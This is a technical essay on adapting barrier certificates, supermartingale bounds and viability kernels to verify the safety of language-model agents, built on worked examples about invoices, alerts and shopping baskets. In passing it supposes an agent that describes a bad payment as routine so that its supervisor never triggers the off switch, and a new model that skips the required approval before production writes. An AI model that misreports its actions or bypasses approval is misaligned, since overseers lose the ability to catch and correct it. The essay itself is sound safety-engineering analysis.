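# State Spaces, Safe Sets and Barrier Functions for Language-Model Agents in the Open World

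## What an invariance certificate proves and what it needs

An invariance certificate is a mathematical proof that a system that starts in a safe set of conditions will stay there, or will leave with at most a stated probability. Engineers write such proofs for machines whose laws of motion they know, such as cars, drones and walking robots. Researchers now propose the same method for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a task, choose an action such as sending an email or moving money, see the result and choose again. No equation gives a person's reply to an agent's email, so whether the method can work for agents depends on what the proof assumes.

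*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo gave the exact conditions under which a moving system never leaves a set. The term "barrier certificate" dates from the 2000s, when researchers wanted to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switching. In computer science, Leslie Lamport introduced a similar notion in 1977, safety for programs, which informally means that bad things do not happen.

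### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v. In general, a state consists of the variables that, together with the next action, determine what can happen next or its probabilities. Distance alone is not enough, because a car 20 metres from the wall may be parked or travelling at motorway speed. The dynamics is the rule that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. For the car, this rule comes from school mechanics. The failure set contains the states in which the specified harm has occurred, which here means that the car touches the wall while still moving.

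Now put the car 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. It has hit nothing yet, but it will, because it needs v²/16 = 25 metres to stop. So the safe set, the set of states that the certificate claims the system will not leave, has to be smaller than the set of states without harm. For the car it is every state with d at least v²/16. (This happens to be the viability kernel, the largest set from which some choice of actions avoids failure for ever.)

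Whether the car stays in the safe set depends on its controller. If the controller brakes fully as soon as d falls to v²/16, the safe set is an invariant set, meaning that the system's dynamics never take it out of the set once it is inside. A barrier function proves this. It is a number computed from the state, and if it meets a required condition at each step, the system does not reach failure. Here the barrier function can be h = d − v²/16, the distance in metres that would remain if the car braked fully now. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. Under full braking at the edge, d and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays at zero and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

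That calculation checked only states on the boundary. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023), which treats the harder case of a car following traffic, also certifies a given controller by verifying that it does not let the system out when the state is on the boundary. The method is attractive because a condition on individual moments covers trips of every length, without the need to simulate any of them. The number of steps that a guarantee covers is its horizon, and the car's horizon is indefinite.

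Ames and colleagues describe a version of the condition that holds across the whole safe set. It requires that at every state some action exists that keeps h from falling too fast. A designer can then correct a bad driver with a filter that changes each proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the condition. The counterpart for a software agent is a gate, a program that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect.

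The certificate assumes closed dynamics, meaning that everything that moves the state is a modelled variable, the agent's action or a disturbance with stated limits. If the model leaves out ice on the road, the algebra is still correct, but the certificate no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time. If ice limits braking to 4 metres per second each second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, but the controller still waits until only 25 metres remain before it brakes.

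An agent acts in discrete steps, so the proof is an ordinary induction. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions with the sign reversed: a function B is at most zero on the starting states, above zero on the failure states, and never rises from one step to the next. B therefore stays at or below zero, and the system never reaches a failure state, however many steps it takes. In one of the paper's examples, each step sends the pair (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The function x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 is negative on the whole starting rectangle and positive on the whole unsafe one, and it never rises because each step divides the squared distance from the origin by 10,000.

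Finding the function is often the hard part for engineers, and it is becoming easier to automate. Taheri and colleagues used language models to find certificates for 100 systems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 from a single prompt, and 90 when it also had a store of similar solved problems and feedback from a formal checker. But all 100 problems included the system's equations of motion, which are not available for an agent with an email account.

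### When the next step is a matter of chance

The same email, sent twice, may get two different replies, so a proof that failure never happens will usually be out of reach. A supermartingale certificate settles for a bound on the probability. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give the standard conditions on the function B:

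- B is at least 0 in every state.
- B is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any state outside the failure set, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than B now.

If all of these hold, the probability of ever reaching failure is at most the value of B at the start.

B behaves like the money of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with one cent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding a dollar, because otherwise the average holding would exceed the original cent. The first condition, that B is never negative, rules out debt. With unlimited credit, the gambler could keep doubling the bet until a win came. Ville's inequality generalizes this to any nonnegative process whose expected value never rises (a supermartingale). The probability that the process ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. *Robust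 Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the inequality to bound the chance of leaving a safe set within a fixed number of steps. The failure level does not have to be 1. In *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025), the bound is the highest starting value of B divided by the level that B must reach on the unsafe set.

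Suppose an agent works through a queue of security alerts. At each step the number of unresolved alerts rises by one with probability 0.2 and falls by one with probability 0.8. Ten unresolved alerts count as failure, the agent starts with three, and the task ends when the queue is empty. Let x be the number of alerts and take B(x) = 4^(x−10). This is never negative, and at ten alerts it equals 1. A rise multiplies B by 4 and a fall divides it by 4, so the expected value after one step is

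0.2 × 4B + 0.8 × B/4 = 0.8B + 0.2B = B.

Because the expected value does not rise and the conditions hold, the probability of ever failing from three alerts is at most 4^(−7), or about 0.00006. This system is simple enough to solve exactly, and the true probability is less than 2% below the bound.

So far the certificate shows that the agent probably avoids failure, but not that it finishes the task. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines certificates that show both. One of them pairs B with a second nonnegative function whose expected value drops by at least a fixed amount each step until the system reaches its target. Here the number of alerts can serve as the second function, because it drops by 0.6 per step on average. With three alerts at the start, the task takes about five steps, and the probability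 that it ends with an empty queue and no failure is at least 0.99994.

Bounds are not always this tight. In a one-variable example from Oumer and colleagues, the state starts between 2 and 2.3 and halves at each step, with a little noise, and the unsafe strip lies between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes the state from above the strip to below it. Landing in the strip would take noise of about nine standard deviations, and the process stops once the state leaves the interval from 0 to 3, so the real danger is negligible. But the best cubic polynomial the solver found guarantees only a 0.006 probability of safety, and a polynomial of degree ten guarantees 0.389. A weak bound may therefore be due to the choice of function and be very little evidence that the system is unsafe.

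A strong bound can also mislead if the probabilities behind it are wrong. The certificate in the alert example assumes that alerts arrive with probability 0.2. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected value of B rises by 37.5% at each step and the certificate is no longer valid. Replacing the 4 in B with 7/3 gives a function that satisfies the conditions for every arrival probability up to 0.3, but the bound from three alerts becomes 0.27%, more than forty times weaker. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, make this approach systematic. They treat each unknown quantity as an extra part of the state that never changes, and search for a function that works across the whole range of possible values, which someone still has to specify.

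### Why running for ever is so demanding

The alert agent met the third condition at zero because its task ended there. Suppose instead that it must stay on duty, and that when the queue is empty, a new alert arrives with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing changes. The expected value of B after one step from zero is then 0.8 × 4^(−10) + 0.2 × 4^(−9), which is 1.6 times its value at zero. The third condition therefore fails when the queue is empty, which looks like the safest state.

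No other function can fix this, because failure is now certain. A run of ten arrivals would cause failure from any queue length, and such a run has a probability of about one in ten million. An agent that never stops will eventually encounter one, so the only valid upper bound on its probability of ever failing is 1.

Starting from three alerts, the agent takes about 2.3 million steps on average to fail, so losing the indefinite guarantee does not make it dangerous. We can still guarantee a limit on the probability of failure over a finite number of steps. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) reviews conditions that let the expected value rise a little at each step. In the simplest case, the failure bound is the starting value plus the permitted rise times the number of steps. For the alert agent the rise is at most 0.6 × 4^(−10), so the probability of failure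 over 10,000 steps is at most about 0.6%. Somewhere past 1.7 million steps the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. Chen and colleagues remark that the field turned to finite horizons because safety over an infinite horizon is hard to achieve for most practical systems.

Cao and colleagues point to the same problem in systems with Gaussian noise, where arbitrarily large shocks are rare but possible. Such a system eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1. It may still reach its target first, and a certificate for a task that ends can use this. For a system that runs indefinitely, *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives a method that works if the probability of failing after a given time shrinks exponentially as that time moves later, but not if the risk per unit of time stays constant. When the method applies, the distant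 future adds only a small, known amount of risk, and an ordinary finite-horizon certificate can cover the rest.

One would naively expect each of an agent's actions to carry a small, constant risk. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the specified harm, independently of the others. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Holding that chance to 1% requires a risk of about one in a million per action. If the agent keeps acting forever, any fixed risk above zero makes failure eventually certain. To avoid this, either the risks must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, or the agent must stop acting. Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one for an agent that may repeat its own mistakes or meet someone trying to cause them.

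### The same demands for AI in general

The best-known plan for bringing proofs of this sort to AI is guaranteed-safe AI. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

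The formal version is similar to the car example. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system observes. It returns a set, rather than the single distribution in the alert example, because modellers cannot put a number on every uncertainty. A policy is the rule by which the system picks actions from what it has seen and done. The specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

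An invariance certificate is a special case of this scheme. The state and dynamics belong to the world model, the failure set belongs to the specification, and the barrier function is the evidence that the verifier checks. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a supermartingale certificate gives, is at level 9. They note that "stay in this region" is a routine specification for robots and drones, and contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Even writing that requirement down would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation.

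The certificate proves safety only relative to the world model, so it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and calculate how much confidence an imperfect model allows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps inside the model warrants only (1 − ε)^n confidence in reality. With an error chance of 1 in 10,000 per step, confidence over 10,000 steps is 37%, even if the proof is flawless.

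Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the horizon. Developers can deploy a system for a fixed term, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This gives any task a definite end, which is what made the alert example work. The approach assumes that stopping is harmless, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they ask for a trustworthy backup. Risk also accumulates across renewals, and a hundred consecutive terms, each with an independent 1% risk, give the same 63% total risk.

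An engineer who wants a certificate for an agent that answers a company's email and pays its invoices has to supply a state with its dynamics, a safe set and a barrier function. Two numbers were enough for the car's state, but this agent's next action may depend on every word it has read, and the consequences depend on bank balances, other people's software and what a supplier intends. The safe set has to exclude situations in which nothing bad has happened yet but harm can no longer be prevented. An agent that has emailed a password to a stranger may be in such a situation, like the car at 10 metres. The barrier function has to be a number that a program can compute from what it observes before each action, and the engineer needs a reason to believe that this number will behave as the proof requires even when a person acts next.

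## What can serve as the state of a language-model agent

For the agent that answers email and pays invoices, an engineer could choose almost anything as the state, from every fact about the world down to two yes-or-no facts about a server. A certificate can rest on a candidate only if it passes four tests:

- Given the current state and the next action, earlier history adds no information about the next state. This is the Markov condition. If it fails, the model must instead allow for everything that the missing history could make happen.
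- The checker, which is usually the gate, can read the state before each action takes effect.
- The agent cannot falsify it.
- The engineer can express the harm in it, by stating which states belong to the failure set.

The car's distance and speed meet all four requirements. They determine what the brakes can still achieve, sensors can measure them, the driver cannot fake them, and they can be used to define a crash as a distance of zero at a speed above zero.

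### From the whole world to the transcript

If any state satisfies the Markov condition, the state of the whole world does, and it includes every harm. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) start from this state when they adapt the safety filters of control engineering to language-model agents. Their world state can include how much risk a user will tolerate. They define failure by outcomes rather than by text, so a shopping agent fails when the user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living. Because no program can read the state of the world, they model the agent as working from an encoding of its recent observations and actions, going back at most as far as its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) allows.

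The transcript is the record of every prompt, tool call and reply so far. A gate can read it, and it trivially satisfies the Markov condition because it contains all the recorded history. This helps little in practice because transcripts grow with every step and hardly ever repeat, so nobody can estimate from past cases what tends to follow a given one. The transcript also contains only what the agent saw and wrote. If the gate searches the text for an approval, the agent or a stranger whose email it opens can falsify the state by writing "the manager approved this".

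Even the trivial argument fails once the transcript is incomplete. Agent software often shortens a long transcript by replacing older text with a summary. If the summary omits that a manager withdrew an approval, histories with different consequences look the same. The gate can avoid this by keeping its own full log, since it does not have to read the same text as the model. Persistent memory, meaning notes that the agent saves for later sessions, causes a similar problem. The contents of these notes depend on earlier sessions, which are not in the current transcript.

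Memory also affects what the agent decides to do, and how much this matters depends on the design of the certificate. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) bound the risk for every way of choosing among the permitted actions, even if the choice depends on the entire transcript. Their state can therefore leave out any memory that does not change what an action does. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) instead learn the probability of moving from each state to the next without recording the action separately, so the probabilities also reflect the agent's habits. A new note in memory or a new model can then make them wrong. They name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results.

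### Adding the software environment

The engineer can add files, permissions, account balances, sent mail and the agent's saved notes to the state. The gate then reads the balance from the bank's records rather than from the agent's description of it, and the state no longer omits the agent's persistent memory. Whether the agent can falsify this state depends on what it can write to, so an approval log that it can edit is no safer than the transcript.

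Other users are harder to deal with because they can change the state between the gate's check and the agent's action. Suppose the gate correctly sees that a folder contains only old drafts and allows the agent to delete it, but a colleague saves a signed contract there before the deletion runs. The engineer can lock the folder between the check and the action, or model colleagues' edits as a disturbance with stated limits, for example that they may add files at any moment but cannot change permissions. Under that model, the gate has to refuse the deletion because a colleague could add a file before it runs.

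This state is also too large for anyone to learn its dynamics from logs, and it omits anything the company's software doesn't record, such as whether a supplier's new bank account belongs to a fraudster.

### Probabilities over what nobody can observe

The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process. A hidden state changes according to Markov dynamics, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. In place of the hidden state one can use the belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, give the rule for updating it. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a hidden state s′ is proportional to

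O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b is the old belief, P is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of observing o in s′, and the sum runs over every possible s.

Suppose that 5% of the emails announcing new bank details are fraudulent. Suppose also that 60% of the fraudulent emails and 3% of the genuine ones come from an unfamiliar address. The email does not change who owns the account, so only the observation changes the probability of fraud. An unfamiliar address raises it from 5% to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03), or about 51%.

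If the model behind it is right, the belief state satisfies the Markov condition, because it keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the future. It can also represent harms outside the company's software, but only as probabilities. Avalos and colleagues point out that updating it exactly requires a model of the environment and a sum over all hidden states, which is feasible only for small problems. Researchers often train a neural network to compress the history instead, with no guarantee that the result keeps the relevant information. Avalos and colleagues offer guarantees for their learned update, but their learner has access to the true state during training. That is realistic in a simulator, where a program can read the state from memory, but not when the state includes something like a supplier's intentions.

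Other people can also manipulate a belief. A fraudster who takes over the supplier's real mailbox writes from a familiar address, and the same calculation then lowers the probability of fraud to about 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 60% is based on fraudsters who did not take over the supplier's mailbox.

A more cautious gate can track a set of possible states without assigning them probabilities. Pandya and colleagues note that one encoded state may correspond to several real ones, and that safety then requires that none of them be a failure, though they treat the encoded state as a single estimate to simplify the exposition. A gate that follows the cautious rule would hold the payment until someone phones the supplier on a known number and rules out fraud.

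### An approval that goes missing

The remaining candidate is an abstraction, which maps the full situation to a few variables. Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. Three facts give at most eight states, so logs can contain thousands of visits to each, and a gate can look the facts up quickly. But the abstraction may merge situations that should be kept separate.

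Suppose an agent maintains a shop's website, and the harm is an unapproved change to the production directory, which holds the files that customers see. In one transcript, the agent gets an engineer's approval for a change, then enters the production directory with write permission. In another, it enters with the same permission but has asked nobody for approval. The facts "in the production directory" and "has write permission" do not distinguish the two transcripts. A third fact in the state, which an auditor sets after each write, records whether an unapproved change has happened, so the state can represent the harm only after it occurs.

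Now suppose the logs come from a careful agent that made 1,000 production writes, all of them approved. None caused harm, so a standard 95% upper limit on the risk of a write from this state is 0.3%. The company then switches to a new model that doesn't ask for approval. It reaches the same abstract state without an approval, the gate allows the write, and harm is certain. More logs from the careful agent would bring the certified risk closer to zero, but the real risk would still be 100%.

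Logs that mix approved and unapproved actions would not solve the problem. If the old agent had skipped approval a tenth of the time, the estimated risk would be about 10%, which reflects that agent's habits and is little help in predicting the next agent's risk. The Markov condition fails because the outcome depends on whether someone gave approval earlier, even when the abstract state and the action are known.

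Adding the approval to the state as a fact makes the two transcripts lead to different states, and the gate then blocks the write in the one without approval. The state or the recorded action also has to specify which change the engineer approved, since approval to correct a typo does not cover deleting the price list. The gate should read the approval from a system that only the engineer can write to. When Baheri and Wei deleted the confirmation fact from their test environment, a statistical test on the logs detected the loss, but passing such a test does not prove that the facts suffice.

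A state can also leave out time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their state records only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are therefore in the same state, although only the second is about to break the rule. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state, which fixes this problem.

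### When an abstraction is sound

An abstraction can leave out many details of a situation and still support a valid certificate. The map α takes each full situation to an abstract state. The abstraction is sound if, whenever action a can take situation x to situation x′, the abstract model permits a to take α(x) to α(x′). Every real failure must also map to an abstract failure state. By induction, every real run then corresponds to a permitted run of the abstract model. If no permitted run from the starting state reaches failure, no real run does either.

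When outcomes are random, the abstract model assigns each pair of abstract state and action a set of probability distributions. The set must contain the true distribution over next abstract states for every situation that α merges into that state. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes this method, which includes the variation within an abstract state in the transition model instead of bounding the approximation error separately.

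For the website agent without the approval fact, the probability that a write causes harm is 0 in one transcript and 1 in the other, so the set has to include both. The certificate has to hold in the worst case, so the gate must block every production write. This is sound, but the agent can no longer do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found a similar tension across the field. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the task and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

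In Baheri and Wei's version, the engineer lists the states that could follow each state and action, and the logs narrow down the probabilities. Including extra states only weakens the bound, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. They also show how a small violation of the Markov condition affects the failure bound. If the lists are complete and the next-state probabilities for any two histories in the same abstract state differ by at most η in total, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. With η at 0.02 and a ten-step task, that is 10 percentage points. The next-state probabilities for approved and unapproved writes differ by 2, the largest possible value, so the maximum increase reaches 100 percentage points after one step. The engineer has to declare η in advance because it must hold for every reachable history, and the logs contain only some of them.

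### Learned models and their measured error

A program can also learn the abstraction from data, as part of a world model that predicts the results of actions. The ideal for such a model is bisimulation, the standard used in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021). Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same labels, such as "unsafe", and every action gives them the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states preserves all the information needed for a certificate about those labels.

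A learned model achieves this only approximately, so Delgrange and colleagues measure its error as the distance between the real and predicted distributions over next abstract states, averaged over the states and actions that a given policy visits. They show how to estimate this average from samples with a stated confidence. An error bound that holds at every state would be closer to the soundness condition, but they note that it is often infeasible to measure.

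A low average error can hide a model's failure to detect missing approvals. Suppose that one in 1,000 logged production writes was unapproved, and that the learned model predicts harm with probability 0.001 for all of them. Its error is 0.001 on each approved write and 0.999 on the unapproved one, which averages to about 0.002. Yet a gate that relied on this model would let a new agent make unapproved writes repeatedly. The measured error applies only to the policy that produced the logged visits, so it no longer holds once the agent is replaced. Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the system keeps returning to all its states. This is true in training that restarts after every episode, but it fails in deployment if an agent deletes a company's only database, because the system can't return to its earlier states.

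A state abstraction can predict reward accurately and still omit facts that matter for safety. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) uses learned facts as the abstraction for a language-model agent. If the abstraction is within ε of a bisimulation, the best expected score in the abstract model is within ε/(1 − γ) of the real one, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of one unit of reward. More importantly, an approved and an unapproved write may earn the same score, since both update the website. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a fact needed to choose a safe action. They add that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The error on the actions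 an agent takes can therefore be worse than the average.

Collecting more data helps with only part of this. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that, for household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the failure probability in their learned model to be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. Their experiments used 30 per task. They acknowledge that even the full number would not make up for an abstraction that omits something relevant. Checking directly for omissions tends to require the missing information. For example, *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) describes an audit of a learned representation, and the audit takes the full state as one of its inputs.

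In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents update the measured error as they learn. This research agenda describes current estimators as conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states. In its example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts there, so a verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This works if the abstract state distinguishes the shortcut from the corridor. If the website agent's abstract state has no approval fact, an unapproved write has the same abstract state and action as 1,000 harmless writes, so the verifier would have no basis for marking it as uncertified.

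## Which states count as safe

After choosing a state, the engineer has to decide which of its values count as safe. Like the car 10 metres from the wall, an agent can be in a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but harm will follow whatever it does. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls such states unviable. The invoice agent is in an unviable state if it has scheduled a payment to a fraudster and the bank will no longer cancel it, even though the money is still in the account.

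Removing the unviable states leaves the viability kernel, a concept from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) also defines the kernel for tasks that end. From each state in this version of the kernel, the system can avoid failure either forever or until it reaches a target, such as an agent's finished task.

### A basket with a deadline

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a basket of items that cost $15 each. The agent can take five more actions before six o'clock, when the shop charges for whatever is in the basket. Each action adds an item, removes one or changes nothing. The agent fails if the shop charges more than $50, which happens if the basket holds four or more items.

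With eight items in the basket, the agent can remove five and pay $45 for the other three. With nine, removing five leaves four, which cost $60. The agent has bought nothing yet in either case, but only the state with eight items is in the viability kernel.

A program can find the kernel by repeated deletion. It starts with every state outside the failure set, and on each pass it keeps only the states from which the agent can still take some action whose every possible result is in the set. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) states this test for systems with finitely many states. Here a state consists of the number of items, n, and the number of actions left, r. The first pass deletes baskets of five or more with one action left, because at least four items will remain when the shop charges. The second deletes baskets of six or more with two actions left, because every action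 from there leads to a state already deleted. The fifth deletes baskets of nine or more with five actions left, and the sixth deletes nothing.

The states that remain are those with n ≤ 3 + r, so h = 3 + r − n can serve as the barrier function. Removing an item leaves h unchanged, doing nothing lowers it by 1, and adding an item lowers it by 2. If a gate blocks every action that would make h negative, the agent can shop freely while h is large but can only remove items once h reaches zero. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a version of the algorithm that deletes state-action pairs as well as states. In each state, the gate should allow exactly the actions whose pairs remain.

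Without the gate, an agent with eight items could add a ninth. Aubin contrasts the viability kernel with the invariance kernel, the set of states from which every possible course of events avoids failure. A basket must satisfy n + r ≤ 3 to be in the invariance kernel. With five actions left, even an empty basket is outside it, because an agent without a gate could add five items and pay $75.

The deletion test allows for influences beyond the gate's control by considering every possible result of an action. Suppose the shop's website sometimes rejects a request to remove an item. The largest recoverable basket shrinks from eight items to seven if the site can reject at most one request, and to three if it can reject any number. Massiani and colleagues define the kernel as the states from which failure can be avoided with probability 1, which also gives three items if each removal fails independently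 1% of the time. An engineer who accepts some risk can allow larger baskets. At that 1% failure rate, the chance of overspending is 4.9% from eight items, about 0.1% from seven and about 0.001% from six.

The agent is therefore safer away from the edge. Massiani and colleagues build on a measure of robustness that counts the actions that keep a state recoverable. The agent has one such action with a basket of eight and all three with a basket of six. In one of their simulations, an agent has to walk past a cliff and is trained with a reward for varying its choices. The stronger this reward, the further the agent stays from the cliff and the longer it takes to arrive.

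### Sets that are too large

With finitely many states, the deletion ends after at most as many passes as there are states. Stopping early is dangerous because three passes, for example, establish only that the agent can avoid failure for three more steps, and they leave the basket of nine in the set. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls the unfinished result an approximation from above. Any set whose states all pass the test is an approximation from below, and the engineer can use it safely without finding the whole kernel. The states with at most three items in the basket form such a set, since the agent can always leave the basket alone.

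Testing an agent by running it has the same weakness as ending the deletion early. Aubin points out that a simulation covers a finite number of steps, and nothing guarantees that the number is large enough. For example, a tester who watched the basket of nine for four actions would see no overspending.

Continuous systems introduce further errors, since programs usually work on a grid of sample states. The standard algorithm, devised by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, approximates the kernel from outside, so its result generally includes some states that are not in the kernel (*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, 2017). *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) also warns that a computed kernel may classify unsafe states as safe, and offers a method that may exclude safe states but never includes unsafe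 ones. In *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990) show that deleting only the boundary points from which the system must leave often achieves nothing, because taking the set's closure puts those points back. Their algorithm instead deletes a small ball around each of these points.

Software agents have mostly discrete states, and the main obstacle is how many there are. According to Aubin, the tables that these algorithms use become very large above four or five dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to replace the tables and obtains candidate barrier functions for robots with up to 13 state variables. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an agent give about a million states, which a computer can handle, but no program can list all possible transcripts.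 Pandya, Bland and colleagues avoid listing them by training a guardrail to estimate which states are recoverable in shopping and driving tasks.

### If the agent can always stop

The basket of nine is beyond recovery only because the shop charges at six whether or not the agent confirms the order. If the shop waited for confirmation, the agent could abandon a basket of any size. Abandoning it would be a safe stop, an action that ends the task and, by assumption, causes no harm.

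If the agent has a safe stop, the engineer can define a safe set without any search. The set contains every state from which the agent can stop, plus the stopped states. It passes the deletion test immediately, because stopping always leads to a state inside the set. The gate then only has to check whether the next action could cause the harm directly and whether the agent could still stop afterwards.

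This convenience depends on the assumption that stopping is harmless. If an agent steering a ship through a harbour stops sending commands, the ship keeps moving. Suppose a trading agent has bought $1 million of shares and is about to sell futures to offset any loss on them. If the gate stops the agent between the two trades and the market falls by 5%, the agent's owner loses $50,000. If an agent takes a booking service offline to move its database and stops halfway, customers can't use the service.

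In such cases the engineer needs a backup routine that brings the system to rest, as Dalrymple and colleagues require for a moving car. In their sketch, the backup has its own, smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold, so that the backup can take over in time. The safe set then consists of the states from which the backup can meet its specification. For the car in front of the wall, the backup is full braking.

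The booking agent's backup might be to restore a copy of the database, which takes twenty minutes. The gate would then allow the move to start only if a copy exists and customers can do without the service for twenty minutes longer than planned. The trading agent's backup is to sell the shares. How safe this is depends on how far the price can fall before the sale goes through, which other traders determine.

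A stop that is easy to trigger also gives outsiders some control over the agent. If the gate halts the invoice agent whenever an email looks fraudulent, anyone can delay the company's payments by sending such an email.

### Safe sets for effects on people

A safe set is much harder to define when the harm is to people's interests, because nobody can list every way an agent might damage them. The engineer might therefore define the safe set as the states in which people can still correct or stop the agent, and rely on them to recognize harm. Parts of this are easy to check, such as that the off switch works and that the agent can't revoke the operator's access. Dalrymple and colleagues count hardware with a provable time limit or a remote kill switch among the tasks that do not need a complex specification. They also describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the AI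 system and a person as two players with the same goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the system has to use the person's feedback to do well.

But the ability to stop an agent prevents harm only if someone uses it in time. An agent that makes one payment per second makes 600 between the checks of a supervisor who looks every ten minutes. The supervisor also relies on the agent's reports, so an agent that describes a bad payment as routine can keep anyone from using a working off switch. To rule this out, the state would have to include the supervisor's beliefs, which no gate can observe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's openness to correction, as an example of conditions that make a system safer without ensuring that it behaves safely.

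Alternatively, the engineer could require that people can undo the agent's effects. In Aubin's theory, the capture basin of a target is the set of states from which the system can reach the target in finite time without leaving the permitted states. If the target is the situation before the agent acted, the capture basin contains the states from which someone can still restore that situation without harm.

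The condition about the way back is important. If the shop gives refunds, the owner of the nine-item basket can recover the $60, but only after the overspending has happened, and a rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. Massiani and colleagues make the general point that a system that has left the viability kernel can return only by passing through a failure state.

A more basic problem with reversibility is that people remember. Suppose an agent emails a customer's medical details to the wrong person, who reads them before the agent has the message deleted. Every file is back to its earlier state, but the recipient still knows the details. Taken literally, a reversibility requirement would forbid almost every email, since nobody can make a reader forget. The engineer therefore has to list what must return to its earlier value, such as balances, files and permissions, and the certificate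 covers only those items.

Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple have suggested building safety conditions on boundaries. On this view, a person, a company or a computer system has an inside that others should not enter or alter without consent. To formalize this, Tsiokos divides the state into an inside, an outside and the boundary variables through which the two exchange information and resources. A supplier's public email address is then part of its boundary, while its payroll records are inside. Emailing that address uses the boundary as the supplier intended, but guessing a password to read the payroll records bypasses it. Because a crossing is an event, the state has to record whether one has happened. The gate also has to read consent from a source that the agent cannot write to, as it did with the engineer's approval in the website example.

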